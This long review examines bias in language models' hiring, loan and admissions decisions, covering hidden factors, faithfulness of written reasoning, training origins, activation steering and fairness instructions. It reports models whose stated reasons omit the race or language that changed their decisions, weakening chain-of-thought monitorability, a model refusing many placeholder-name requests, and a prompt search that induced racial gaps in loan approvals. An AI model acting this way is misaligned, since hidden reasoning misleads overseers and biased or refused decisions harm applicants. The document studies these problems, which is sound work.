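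The biases run in the same direction as in most of Gao and colleagues' yes-or-no hiring tests, but their sizes differ. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured women by 2.9 points in this study and by 0.03 in Gao's, while Grok 4.1 Fast favoured Black candidates by about 3 points in this study and by 0.4 in Gao's. Because the prompts and resumes differ, we can't tell from these studies whether written reasoning made the gaps larger.

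A dash means that no result was reported. Religion has a dash for six of the seven models because their reasoning cited it too often, and the method can drop a factor for that reason before testing whether it changes decisions. The dashes therefore don't show whether those models treat religious groups differently.

The language results are the most useful finding, because an ordinary audit of names would miss them. In one example, "Li Wei", a dental hygienist with a credit score of 584, asked to borrow $3,064. When the application was full of grammatical errors, Gemma 3 12B rejected it and wrote that the score was too low. When the English was flawless, the model approved it and stressed the low debt and stable job. Its reasoning mentioned language in only 1 percent of the cases where the quality of the English changed the decision. Gemma 3 27B did something similar with a $73,937 holiday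 loan. It called the holiday a "significant red flag" when the application was casually worded, but judged that the applicant's finances outweighed that concern when the wording was formal.

Fluent English is a proxy for national origin and education. In the admissions task, both Gemma models favoured minority applicants by about 5 points. A test of names or stated race could therefore make such a model appear to help minorities, even though it is more likely to refuse a loan to an immigrant who writes imperfect English.

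A factor that influences decisions can be missing from the stated reasoning in one task but mentioned in another. In hiring, English proficiency changed acceptance by 21.5 points, but it didn't count as unverbalised because it appeared in the stated reasoning 79 percent of the time.

QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, also favored resumes that mentioned Spanish, by 4 points, although the job didn't call for it. In a small follow-up with four other models, adding Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while adding French or German changed it by −2.5 to 2 points. None of the follow-up results was significant after correction. Arcuschin and colleagues take the pattern as a sign that the models respond partly to ethnicity, but it could also arise because Spanish is more useful than French or German in most American workplaces.

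### How reliable are these results?

Asking a model to write the test pairs saves labour but can introduce other changes. The quality check removed 42 percent of the candidate factors. For example, making resumes "longer" also added achievements, and making an applicant "older" also added experience. One researcher rated 75 pairs by hand and was within one point of GPT-5.2's rating in 80 percent of cases, so some flawed pairs probably got through. Some of the race tests added membership of a historically Black fraternity instead of changing a name. An extra line may help any applicant, as the Singapore resumes showed.

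The study has no paraphrase baseline, but one of its side experiments gives an idea of how much an unrelated edit can change acceptance. The researchers reran nine factors on Gemma 3 12B with three sets of newly written pairs. The four factors that the search had flagged in other models, such as gender and Spanish, changed acceptance by an average of 1.6 points. The other five, which included willingness to relocate and skill with Microsoft Office, changed it by an average of 2.0. An effect of one or two points is therefore not unusual for this method.

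The gender results are harder to dismiss. GPT-4.1 favoured women by 3.0 points in the test for a preference for men, and by 2.9 points in the test for a preference for women. A general advantage for whichever version had "more" of the tested factor would have pushed these results in opposite directions.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for any of the 52 reported effects, since each passed a strict version of McNemar's test. The 95 percent confidence intervals for 17 of them include zero, but the formula behind the intervals treats the two sets of applications as unrelated samples, while McNemar's test accounts for their pairing. For Claude's religion effect, the published interval runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points. An interval that uses the pairing, worked back from the p-value, would run from about 2.2 to 5.2.

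The effect sizes are less certain. They are probably too high on average, because effects inflated by chance are more likely to pass a strict threshold. Arcuschin and colleagues call the sizes lower bounds because the thresholds exclude borderline effects, but that exclusion means the search probably missed some biases, not that the reported sizes are underestimates. The 52 effects also overlap, since six of the hiring tests changed gender in different ways.

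The choice of a 30 percent limit has a limited effect, because only 8 percent of factors had citation rates between 20 and 40 percent in tests on discordant pairs. Most were cited either in more than half of the pairs or hardly ever. Deciding what counts as a citation is a bigger weakness. GPT-5-mini's judgements matched the consensus of two human annotators in 84 of 100 cases, and in most of the others it marked a citation where the annotators found none.

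The definition also counts dismissing a factor as citing it. Grok sometimes listed an applicant's demographic details and then called them "irrelevant to financial underwriting". If those details changed its decisions anyway, the reasoning would be more misleading than if it hadn't mentioned them, but the method would count the bias as verbalised and exclude the case. Grok was also unusually open about race in admissions, which makes a bias easier to find but doesn't remove it. On one test, it discussed race in 67.5 percent of ordinary responses, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1, and sometimes cited it in the applicant's favour.

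The loan data limit what the results show about real lending. One applicant was a janitor who earned $156,564 and wanted $115,486 for a motorcycle. Claude questioned the income and raised the possibility of fraud when the application described the janitor as Caucasian, but called the income strong when the application said African American. Suspicion was reasonable, but it should have applied equally to both versions. Real applications contain fewer such oddities, and they rarely state the applicant's religion. The Claude result therefore shows that a model's stated reasoning can omit a detail that influenced its decision, but it doesn't measure how often religion affects real loans.

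### Tests of newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of the automated search on models from late 2026. Two audits have used other methods to look for demographic effects in newer models. After correction for repeated tests, neither found a significant effect in the OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models it covered, but one found significant effects in two other models.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They changed only the names on job applications, credit files and descriptions of emergency patients. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. In hiring, shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points, and the confidence interval excludes a gap larger than half a point in either direction. Black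 applicants still received slightly higher ratings, by 0.047 points on a five-point scale.

That is strong evidence against a 3-point effect of names in the applications tested. But there were only 12 basic profiles in each area, and few may have been borderline. The main test was also run with written reasoning off where possible. In a small rerun with reasoning on, the rating difference was closer to zero.

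*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) tested four models on CVs with explicit and implicit demographic cues. In two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, the cues did not significantly change scores or rankings. Shortlists did change, but in Luna about as much as when the researchers reran the same CVs, and in Sol less. The researchers warn that this variation between runs can hide a bias, so the result does not prove there is none. The other two models did show significant effects. One scored CVs 0.12 points higher when they described a woman instead of a man. In the other, Laya, stating the candidate's gender changed the CV's rank by a similar amount for men and women.

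These audits are evidence against large demographic effects in newer OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, but not in every system an employer might use. They do not cover grammatical errors or informal writing, so the unlisted factors that the automated search found remain untested in these models.

### What written reasoning is worth as evidence

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models often justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotype behind them, as *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. For *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026), three researchers annotated 257 chains of thought from tests of gender bias. The reasoning was about equally coherent for every kind of answer, and some logically correct chains ended in a biased answer.

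Arcuschin and colleagues cite an experiment in which reasoning models acknowledged planted hints, such as a professor's supposed answer, 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for other models. Their own comparison found no similar advantage for biases that nobody had planted. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and an ordinary model built on the same base each had three unverbalised biases in the loan task. Both models' reasoning cited about 97 percent of the factors that passed the significance test, but the factors tested include income and credit scores, which any loan explanation would mention.

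*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers help to predict their behaviour. About 7 percent of leading models' explanations misled every predictor, compared with about 15 percent for two very small models. The study attributes most of these failures to difficulty in putting the relevant considerations into words, not to an attempt to hide social bias. However, an explanation that helps to predict a model's decisions can still be poor evidence that they are fair. If debt and income settle most loan decisions, an explanation that cites only those factors will predict most of them correctly, even if the model changes 3 percent of its decisions because of the applicant's religion.

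*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) studied a related task, in which models put the basis of a given decision into words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 were the most accurate. Two small models correctly identified whether a factor counted for or against the person only 71 to 76 percent of the time. When nothing in the prompt seemed to support an adverse decision, smaller models sometimes invented a reason, much as the mortgage models cited credit histories that weren't in the file. Accuracy differed between social groups only in the less accurate models.

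Asking a model about its attitudes to groups is no substitute for testing its decisions. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) told six older models about a choice someone had made and asked which group that person probably belonged to. More advanced models showed less bias in their answers. But when the models played characters from different groups, the characters' choices differed in nearly all the simulations. Playing a character differs from judging an applicant, so this is only indirect evidence about hiring or lending.

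Models' accounts of their own tasks can also depend on the wording of the question. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models about the purpose of some earlier ranking requests. When given a list of possible answers, the models labelled 70 percent of the disguised bias tests as fairness tests, but also 74 percent of control requests that contained no demographic contrast. Without the list, they gave that answer only 2 percent of the time.

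Models' reasoning may also be becoming less informative, though most of the evidence concerns misbehaviour by AI agents. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reported that monitoring a model's reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. A year later, the outlook was worse. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong forum post, quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra as reporting that the model's reasoning contained less evidence of misbehaviour than that of earlier models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

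OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests one cause, which is that models with better pretraining can solve more problems without writing out the steps. Models may already be able to make hiring and loan decisions this way, since those that Gao and colleagues tested judged whole applications with a single word. If a model can decide without written reasoning, the reasoning it does write can leave out what the decision depended on. No study has yet tracked this for social bias across model generations.

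Written reasoning can still improve a decision. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning before answering reduced stereotyped associations in some models. *A Removal Based Approach* goes further by limiting what the model can use. It prompts the model for a decision and an explanation, deletes the details that the explanation didn't cite, and prompts it again. If the first explanation leaves out religion, a sentence about religion can't affect the second decision. This made explanations more faithful in two model families. The method is harder to apply to grammar or tone, because they are present throughout the application.

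A lender may not see a model's full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the documentation of several AI companies in May 2026 and found that OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the full text, and that some Anthropic models omitted the reasoning by default. A model also writes the summary, so a loan officer who checks it may miss a factor that the original reasoning mentioned.

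## How training puts group associations into a model

Claude Sonnet 4 favoured loan applicants from minority religions without being instructed to, so the preference must have come from its training. Pretraining and post-training can each contribute in different ways.

### From word counts to a loan decision

Suppose a tiny collection of text contains 200 sentences about women called Emily or Lakisha.

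| Sentence | Emily | Lakisha |
|---|---|---|
| "... manages the branch" | 60 | 20 |
| "... works the till" | 40 | 80 |

In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to each way the sentence could continue after the name. Training then adjusts the model to make the real continuation more probable. The measure of error is

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the real continuation of sentence $i$. A model that ignored names would give "manages" a probability of 40 percent every time, because 80 of the 200 sentences continue that way. Its loss would be 0.67. A model that used the names would give "manages" 60 percent after "Emily" and 20 percent after "Lakisha", for a loss of 0.59. Training favours the second model. It would do so whether the counts reflected who really manages branches or only whom writers chose to write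 about.

Now add some sentences about loans that contain no names, in which banks approve 90 percent of managers and 60 percent of cashiers. A model that combined the two patterns would estimate these chances of approval:

$$\text{Emily: } 0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.78$$

$$\text{Lakisha: } 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.66$$

The gap is 12 points, although no sentence in the collection mentions a loan to either woman. The patterns the model learned from ordinary text also affect its answer if it later has to choose "approve" or "deny".

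A real model stores numerical weights instead of counts. Names that appear in similar contexts get similar internal numbers, so even a rare name can pick up associations from other names.

If the loan file states that Lakisha manages a branch, her name should no longer affect the judgement, because this collection links names to loans only through jobs. That may be why adding financial details usually narrowed the racial gaps in the loan tests. But real files always omit something relevant, which a name can still help predict.

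Researchers first measured such associations by comparing the vectors that a model stores for two words. Lin and Li (2025), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, report that tests using prompts predict a model's behaviour better than these comparisons do. One such test gives the model a list of words and asks it to match each with "Julia" or "Ben". When Bhetwal and colleagues had models choose names for sentences, a Mistral model tended to choose women's names for a sentence about a fight with a spouse and older people's names for one about a director who manages ten teams.

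### Dialect and age

In the best-known study of such associations, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave models short texts in African American English or standard American English and asked about the writer. One set paired 2,019 tweets with translations into the other dialect, so the meaning stayed the same. The prompts never mentioned race. The researchers tested twelve model versions, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and compared how probable words such as "intelligent" were after each text.

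The models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the text was the only evidence, they convicted these writers 68.7 percent of the time, compared with 62.1 percent for writers of standard English. For murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7 percent of the time for writers of African American English and 22.8 percent for writers of standard English. Tests with Appalachian English and with noisy text suggested that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not explain the results.

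When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives as their strongest associations. These were the two models trained with human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred ones more likely. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives for African Americans rose from 0.22 in GPT-3, which had no such training, to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, but for African American English it stayed at about −1.1. Larger models also showed less open prejudice but more prejudice about dialect.

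Hofmann and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Web text contains both kinds of prejudice, but developers filter out openly racist text and train models against openly racist answers. Common feedback datasets contained no examples that taught equal treatment of dialects. The researchers didn't test this explanation by adding such examples. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may also differ in other ways, and both are now old. The results matter most for records that preserve someone's own words, such as the transcript of an emergency call.

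Models can also learn false associations from text. According to the US census, working women and men do not differ systematically in age. Yet Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found that women looked younger than men across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. They then measured how strongly GPT-2 Large associated 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chief of staff", with gender and age. The more the model associated a category with men, the more it associated that category with older age, with a correlation of 0.87. Eight other language models showed a similar pattern.

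Guilbeault and colleagues tested whether this affects hiring by having GPT-4o mini write 34,560 resumes for 54 occupations, using women's and men's names matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. On average, the women in these resumes were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 years less experience.

The model then scored the resumes from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and thirty years of added age raised men's scores about 1.2 points more than women's. Older men scored highest, but young women scored above young men. The model had written these resumes itself and their contents differed, so the experiment is better evidence of what the model adds when given only a name than of how it would score two resumes that differ only in the name.

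Models can also exaggerate real patterns. In role-playing simulations by Li and colleagues, differences between groups usually ran in the same direction as among real people but were much larger.

### The same models before and after post-training

In the toy example, a developer could post-train the model on pairs of equivalent loan files that receive the same answer. Lakisha's name would then matter less for loans, although the model might still associate it with cashier work. If most of the examples were warnings against treating Black applicants badly, training could overshoot and make the model favour her. An association would remain if no examples addressed it, as Hofmann and colleagues suspect happened with dialect.

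Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training caused the shift away from favouring white names in their yes-or-no hiring test, but they compared different models, not the same model before and after post-training. GPT-3.5-turbo had also been through post-training, so their explanation can hold only if post-training methods changed after 2023.

Two studies from 2026 compare base models, which have had only pretraining, with their post-trained versions. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten open models choose between two candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. Names signalled race and gender, and graduation dates signalled age. On average, post-training made the models choose Black candidates 1.5 percentage points more often and women 1.1 points more often.

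Nearly all of the racial shift came from two models. Before post-training, Google's Gemma 3 chose Black candidates 7.1 points less often than white ones, and IBM's Granite 4 chose them 6.5 points less often. Afterwards, Gemma's gap was 0.2 points and Granite favoured Black candidates by 1.0. Post-training can therefore remove a preference for white candidates, but most models in this test had no large preference beforehand.

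Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, compared ten matched pairs of base and post-trained models on 177 occupations. Each model made 70,800 choices between two resumes that stated gender, race and disability status. The resumes also differed in qualifications, so the researchers could estimate how much each detail affected the choice. The table gives these effects in log-odds, where zero means no effect.

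| Detail in the resume | Base models | Post-trained models | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, compared with man | 0.026 | 0.126 | 5.0 |
| Black, compared with white | 0.019 | 0.096 | 5.1 |
| Disabled, compared with not disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 2.5 |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 4.5 |
| One more year of experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 4.3 |
| Grades one standard deviation higher | 0.142 | 0.496 | 3.5 |

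A woman would win 50.6 percent of comparisons with an otherwise identical man before post-training and 53.2 percent afterwards. The base models already slightly favoured women and Black candidates, and post-training increased that preference.

Wang and colleagues conclude that post-training amplifies the role of group membership. It did have a larger effect on the models' decisions after post-training, but the same table suggests a more general cause. Base models follow instructions poorly, and their choices here were close to random. Post-training made them respond more strongly to almost everything in the resume. Being a woman helped a candidate about as much as 1.2 years of education before post-training and 1.3 years after it. By the same measure, the disability penalty fell from 1.6 years to 0.9. Measured against grades, however, women's advantage grew by about 40 percent, so a general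 increase in responsiveness doesn't explain all of the change.

Bone and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Qualifications explained 9.3 percent of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5 percent after post-training, while group cues explained 1.5 percent before and 1.6 percent after.

Wang and colleagues also found that the advantage post-trained models gave women and Black candidates fell by nearly half when a resume showed no work experience. The preference therefore depends partly on what else is in the resume.

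To explain why disability fared worse, Wang and colleagues examined Olmo 3's post-training data, all of which its developer has published. The safety examples argued for equal standing on disability 34 percent less often than on gender and 40 percent less often than on race. By the model's final layer, post-training had shifted the effect of stating gender or race towards hiring, and the effect of stating a disability slightly against it. These results fit the explanation that disability fared worse because fewer safety examples argued for it, but comparing three groups in one set of training data can't establish a cause.

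Age showed the most consistent change in the study by Bone and colleagues. Post-training made the models choose older candidates 3.6 points less often on average, with declines in eight of ten models. Granite 4 went from no age gap to a 10-point disadvantage for older candidates. Intermediate versions of Olmo 3 suggest that the change happened during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example answers. That stage also improved the model's use of qualifications more than any other.

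The two changes may be connected. Bone and colleagues changed the graduation date but kept the jobs and skills the same, so older candidates had taken longer to reach the same point. A model that judged careers more closely might count that against them. GPT-4o mini scored older applicants higher, but those applicants also had more experience, so its scores are consistent with this explanation.

Post-training also made the models' decisions more similar. The share of candidates whom at least nine of the ten models usually rejected rose from 5.6 to 17.3 percent. After post-training, this share was 20.1 percent among older candidates and 14.5 percent among younger ones. A candidate could therefore be rejected repeatedly even if employers use different models.

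Other comparisons also suggest that post-training often leaves associations in place. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) prompted models with combinations of a demographic group and an occupation. Post-training raised the expertise scores but left the order of the groups largely unchanged. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) tested models that process both images and text. Their internal representations linked florists and nurses with women, but some answered "male" when they had to choose a gender for an unclear image. This asymmetry existed before post-training, which amplified it.

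Suppressing a group concept may make a model worse at detecting bias. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) drew this conclusion about awareness of race after studying the words "black" and "white", which can refer to colours or to race.

The evidence therefore only partly supports the claim that post-training caused the reversal across generations. The claim is consistent with the results for Gemma 3 and Granite 4, and post-training enlarged the advantages for women and Black candidates in the matched pairs. But neither study tested GPT-3.5-turbo's base model, and most of the base models they tested had no strong preference for white candidates. Changes in pretraining data could also have contributed.

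### A racial difference behind equal approvals

A model that treats groups equally may still hold a latent association, which is group information in its internal activations. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, looked for one in Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 48 layers. They built 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, matched within each pair on credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county. One application in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other had a white name, drawn from 15 names for each group.

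Gemma approved 27.27 percent of the white-named applications and 27.13 percent of the Black-named ones. It decided differently on the two applications in only 22 pairs, favouring the white name in 12 and the Black name in 10. The average difference between its scores for "approve" and "deny" did not vary significantly with race either.

The researchers then compared the activations at the last token of the prompt, where information from the whole application comes together before the model answers. Let $h_{i,B}^{l}$ and $h_{i,W}^{l}$ be the activations at layer $l$ for the Black-named and white-named versions of application $i$. The mean difference vector over $N$ pairs is

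$$\mu^{l} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_{i,B}^{l} - h_{i,W}^{l}\right)$$

The length of the vector grew from near zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. If the names had no consistent effect, the differences would mostly have cancelled out and the vector would have stayed short.

To test whether this difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann used activation steering. They added a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model processed an application:

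$$\tilde{h}^{l} = h^{l} + d\,\alpha\,\mu^{l}$$

Here $d$ is +1 to push towards the Black-named applications and −1 to push towards the white-named ones. The strength $\alpha$ ranged up to 40. The experiment used 100 pairs of applications. Before steering, Gemma had approved 32 of the white-named applications and 31 of the Black-named ones.

Steering had little effect in early and late layers. In layers 18 to 24, at a strength of 40, it turned almost all of the 32 approvals for applicants with white names into denials. The other three combinations changed few decisions. The table compares these results with those expected if the model linked Black names with denial.

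| Original decision | Pushed towards | Expected result | Result in Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White name, approved | Black names | Denied | Almost all denied |
| Black name, approved | White names | Still approved | Few flips |
| White name, denied | Black names | Still denied | Few flips |
| Black name, denied | White names | Approved | Few flips |

Tripathy and Buckmann call this asymmetry a directional bias that testing only the model's decisions can't reveal. Three of the four results fit a link between Black names and denial. A push that only disrupted the model should also have flipped the Black-named approvals.

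The last row doesn't fit, since a push towards white names should have turned some denials into approvals. This may be because denied applications were further from the threshold. Gemma denied more than two thirds of the sample, and many of those applicants may have had very low credit scores.

Qwen2.5-14B, an Alibaba model that also approved both groups equally, showed the opposite asymmetry. Steering was most effective on applications with Black names, and it worked in later layers. This difference between the two models is evidence against the idea that web text simply taught every model to link Black names with bad loans. Differences in post-training or in what the vectors represent could explain the reversal. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering didn't produce reliable flips, because the model became incoherent and gave less than half of its probability to the two permitted answers.

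### Is a latent association a bias?

Steering shows that amplifying a difference in activations can change a decision, but not that the difference affects decisions without amplification. Replacing a white name with a Black one adds the vector once on average, which is a strength of 1. At that strength, approvals differed by 2 in 1,500.

The vector was about 1 percent of the size of the activations, so steering at a strength of 40 adds a vector about 40 percent as large as the activations, a bigger change than any ordinary name would make. Suppose an application's score for "approve" is 2 higher than its score for "deny", and steering closes the gap at a strength of 40. If the effect were proportional, the name alone would shift the gap by only 0.05, which would matter only for an applicant almost exactly on the threshold.

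Tripathy and Buckmann's best reply is a placebo test, in which they repeated the procedure with pairs of white names and pairs of Black names. The resulting vectors were much shorter and flipped far fewer approvals. The model must therefore represent some consistent difference between the two original lists of names, since changing just any name doesn't have as large an effect.

That answers the objection that the vector is only noise from different spellings, but not the objection about strength. When both names come from the same list, their differences tend to cancel out in the average, so the placebo vector should be short, and multiplying it by 40 gives a weaker push. A stricter placebo would scale the vectors to the same length before comparing their effects. With only 15 names per group, the consistent difference could include class or how common the names are, as well as race.

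Another experiment has a similar weakness. The researchers took the difference vector from layer 46, where steering had little effect, and added it at layer 24. It flipped all 32 white-named approvals at a strength of only 10. They conclude that the model keeps amplifying a racial signal in its late layers while learning to ignore it. But the layer 46 vector is longer than the layer 24 vector, so the same strength changes the activations more.

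The vector grew between layers 24 and 46, but only roughly in step with the activations, since it was about 1 percent of their size at both layers. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret the sharp drop in the last layer as a final safeguard against bias. It may instead reflect the routine rescaling that such models apply just before they produce an answer.

The researchers also looked for a representation of race using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features that people can try to interpret. They found no feature that clearly represented race. The information may be spread over many features, or the autoencoders may have been too coarse to isolate it.

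The researchers also could not test whether post-training had suppressed an earlier bias. The base version of Gemma approved every applicant regardless of credit score, so its decisions gave no meaningful comparison.

Tripathy and Buckmann recommend that auditors test a model's activations as well as its decisions. Such tests could show auditors where to look, but the direction of a latent association is a poor predictor of how the model will decide in other tasks. Steering linked Black names with denial in Gemma 3 12B's mortgage decisions, but the same model favoured Black candidates for a software job in the automated search for unverbalised biases.

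## What fairness instructions and internal editing change

An employer who finds that names change a model's decisions can delete the names, tell the model to ignore them, or edit the model's activations while it runs. The result of each remedy gives some evidence of where the bias lies. If the gap in decisions between groups closes when the prompt forbids discrimination, the model can disregard group membership on request. If the gap remains after that instruction but closes after an edit to the activations, the model was still using group information, and the edit acted on at least part of it.

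### Instructions in short scenarios

In the first large test, instructions seemed to be an easy and nearly complete remedy for bias. For *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues had a language model write 70 decision scenarios, each about a paragraph long, on matters such as loans, visas and job offers. This is the DiscrimEval audit that Yang and colleagues later repeated. The team, all at Anthropic, changed the person's age, race and gender and recorded how likely the company's Claude 2.0 was to answer yes. Without a fairness instruction, the model favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and disadvantaged people over 60.

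Two instructions worked especially well. One said that the law forbids considering protected characteristics, and the other also asked the model to imagine a profile with those characteristics removed. The average effect across seven attributes fell to about 0.15 in log-odds, which would raise a 50 percent chance of a yes to 54 percent. To check that the instructions hadn't made every answer alike, Tamkin and colleagues compared the model's answers with and without them and found a correlation of about 0.92. They cautioned that people might give a model longer documents, such as resumes.

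### Resumes with company details

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested longer documents, using 111 real resumes from information technology. Names and pronouns signalled that each candidate was a Black or white man or woman. The simple set-up followed earlier audits. The realistic one added the employer's name, a long description of its culture from its public careers page and sometimes the job's location. Some prompts also told the model to accept only candidates in about the top 10 percent.

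Every prompt contained one of four fairness instructions:

1. A reminder that discrimination is illegal.
2. A warning, taken from Tamkin and colleagues, against discriminating either for or against historically disadvantaged groups.
3. A request to check for hidden assumptions and unnecessary job requirements.
4. A long statement that only job-relevant evidence should count, and that favouring any race replaces one bias with another.

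The table gives the racial gap in interview rates for four open models, averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers favour white candidates.

| Model | Simple set-up | With Meta's culture text | Meta's text, college as the only cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.5 | −2.1 | −2.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | +0.7 | −10.3 | −7.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | −0.5 | −3.8 | −2.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | −1.9 | −11.6 | −7.6 |

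Three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, favoured Black candidates by 6.6 to 8.9 points with Meta's text. They also favoured women, usually by less. The largest of these racial gaps is about three times the largest gap that Gao and colleagues found in favour of Black names, which was 3 points.

Praise for varied backgrounds in Meta's text might have encouraged the models to favour minority candidates. Karvonen and Marks deleted every passage about diversity and reran the commercial models, but gaps of similar size remained.

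Stricter screening explains some of the increase. Mistral accepted about 87 percent of candidates in the simple set-up and 40 percent with Meta's text, which left many more candidates on the borderline. But Mistral's gap also grew from 0.17 to 0.49 in log-odds, which roughly allow for the change in strictness, and Gemma-3 12B's gap changed direction. The company text must therefore have done more than make the models stricter.

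Every run of the experiment included a fairness instruction. The results show that large gaps can exist despite these instructions, but not whether the instructions reduced the gaps, contributed to them or had no effect.

### A college as the only cue

For the last column of the table, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added a line to each resume listing membership in a college's alumni technology network. They used Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, to signal Black candidates, and Georgetown and Emory, in the same two cities, to signal white ones. The gaps reached 7.6 points, so deleting names would not have eliminated the bias.

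Colleges matched on location and rough standing also still differ in prestige and in what they teach. Karvonen and Marks answer this objection by noting that their internal edit removed most of the college effect, even though it targeted race as signalled in separate artificial scenarios.

### Reasons that mention neither race nor gender

Asking models for one or two sentences of reasoning before the answer changed the gaps unpredictably. Karvonen and Marks report that it eliminated the racial bias with Meta's text, but their detailed figures still show an average gap of almost 4 points for GPT-4o. When they added the top-10-percent rule, the three commercial models they tested favoured Black candidates by 4.6 to 7.7 points.

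Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasons for mentions of race or gender and found none. They then examined Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning, which was longer, on 63 resumes for which its decision depended on the demographic cue, and again found no mention of either. One of these resumes described a career in military IT. Claude accepted it under the name "Tamika Williams", and its written reason was that the skills were transferable. It rejected the same resume under the name "Todd Baker", partly on the stated ground that the experience was mostly in government and the military.

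### Other tests of instructions

An instruction can reduce a model's bias score to zero by making it give every applicant the same decision. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) gave two small models invented applicants whose names suggested one of four racial groups. Their bias score is zero when changing the group never changes the decision. A plain instruction not to discriminate raised Gemma 2B's score in hiring from 8.6 to 20.3. When they told it that disregarding demographic characteristics was "very important", the score fell to zero because the model rejected everyone. The same kinds of instruction made the other model, Llama 3.2 3B, accept nearly everyone.

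Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, had five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, score 60 resumes in a standard Japanese format from 1 to 10. Resumes with women's names scored 0.16 points higher than those with men's names. When the models were told to disregard name and gender, and not to infer gender from the name, the gap was 0.14 points. The margin of error rules out a reduction of more than about 0.07 points, so the instruction probably removed less than half of the gap. The researchers tried only one wording of the instruction.

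They also replaced the names with a placeholder, and the gap almost vanished because the man's and woman's versions were then the same text. The models still gave these identical versions different scores 17 percent of the time. GPT-4o refused 42 percent of requests that contained the placeholder, so an employer who deletes names should check that the model still answers.

Fairness instructions had mixed effects on loan decisions too. They closed an approval gap in GPT-4 Turbo but widened some of the gaps that Agarwal and colleagues measured in smaller models.

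Prompts can also create a gap. Tripathy and Buckmann started with Gemma 3 12B, which approved mortgages equally for Black and white names. They had a second model search for instructions that would lower approvals for Black names. The most effective instruction cut the approval rate for Black names to 10.0 percent, compared with 37.6 percent for white names.

Tripathy and Buckmann stress that none of the four instructions they found explicitly calls for racial bias. But the two that produced gaps above 20 points told the model to consider the applicant's name, while the two that didn't mention names produced gaps of 7.8 and 1.8 points. A lender is therefore unlikely to create a 20-point gap by accident, but vague language about "stability" or "pedigree" could create a smaller one.

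### How affine concept editing works

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove group information inside the model. They used affine concept editing, which *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) developed to control when models refuse requests. This method moves activations to a neutral point between two groups, whereas activation steering, used as a diagnostic on mortgage decisions, pushes them towards one group.

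The method has four steps at each layer $l$:

1. Average the activations for each group. With $X_+$ and $X_-$ as texts about the two groups and $h^l(x)$ as the activations for text $x$,
$$r_+^l = \mathbb{E}_{x \in X_+}[h^l(x)], \qquad r_-^l = \mathbb{E}_{x \in X_-}[h^l(x)]$$
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each component by its standard deviation $\sigma^l$, so that components with naturally large values don't dominate. A tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Then scale the result to length 1:
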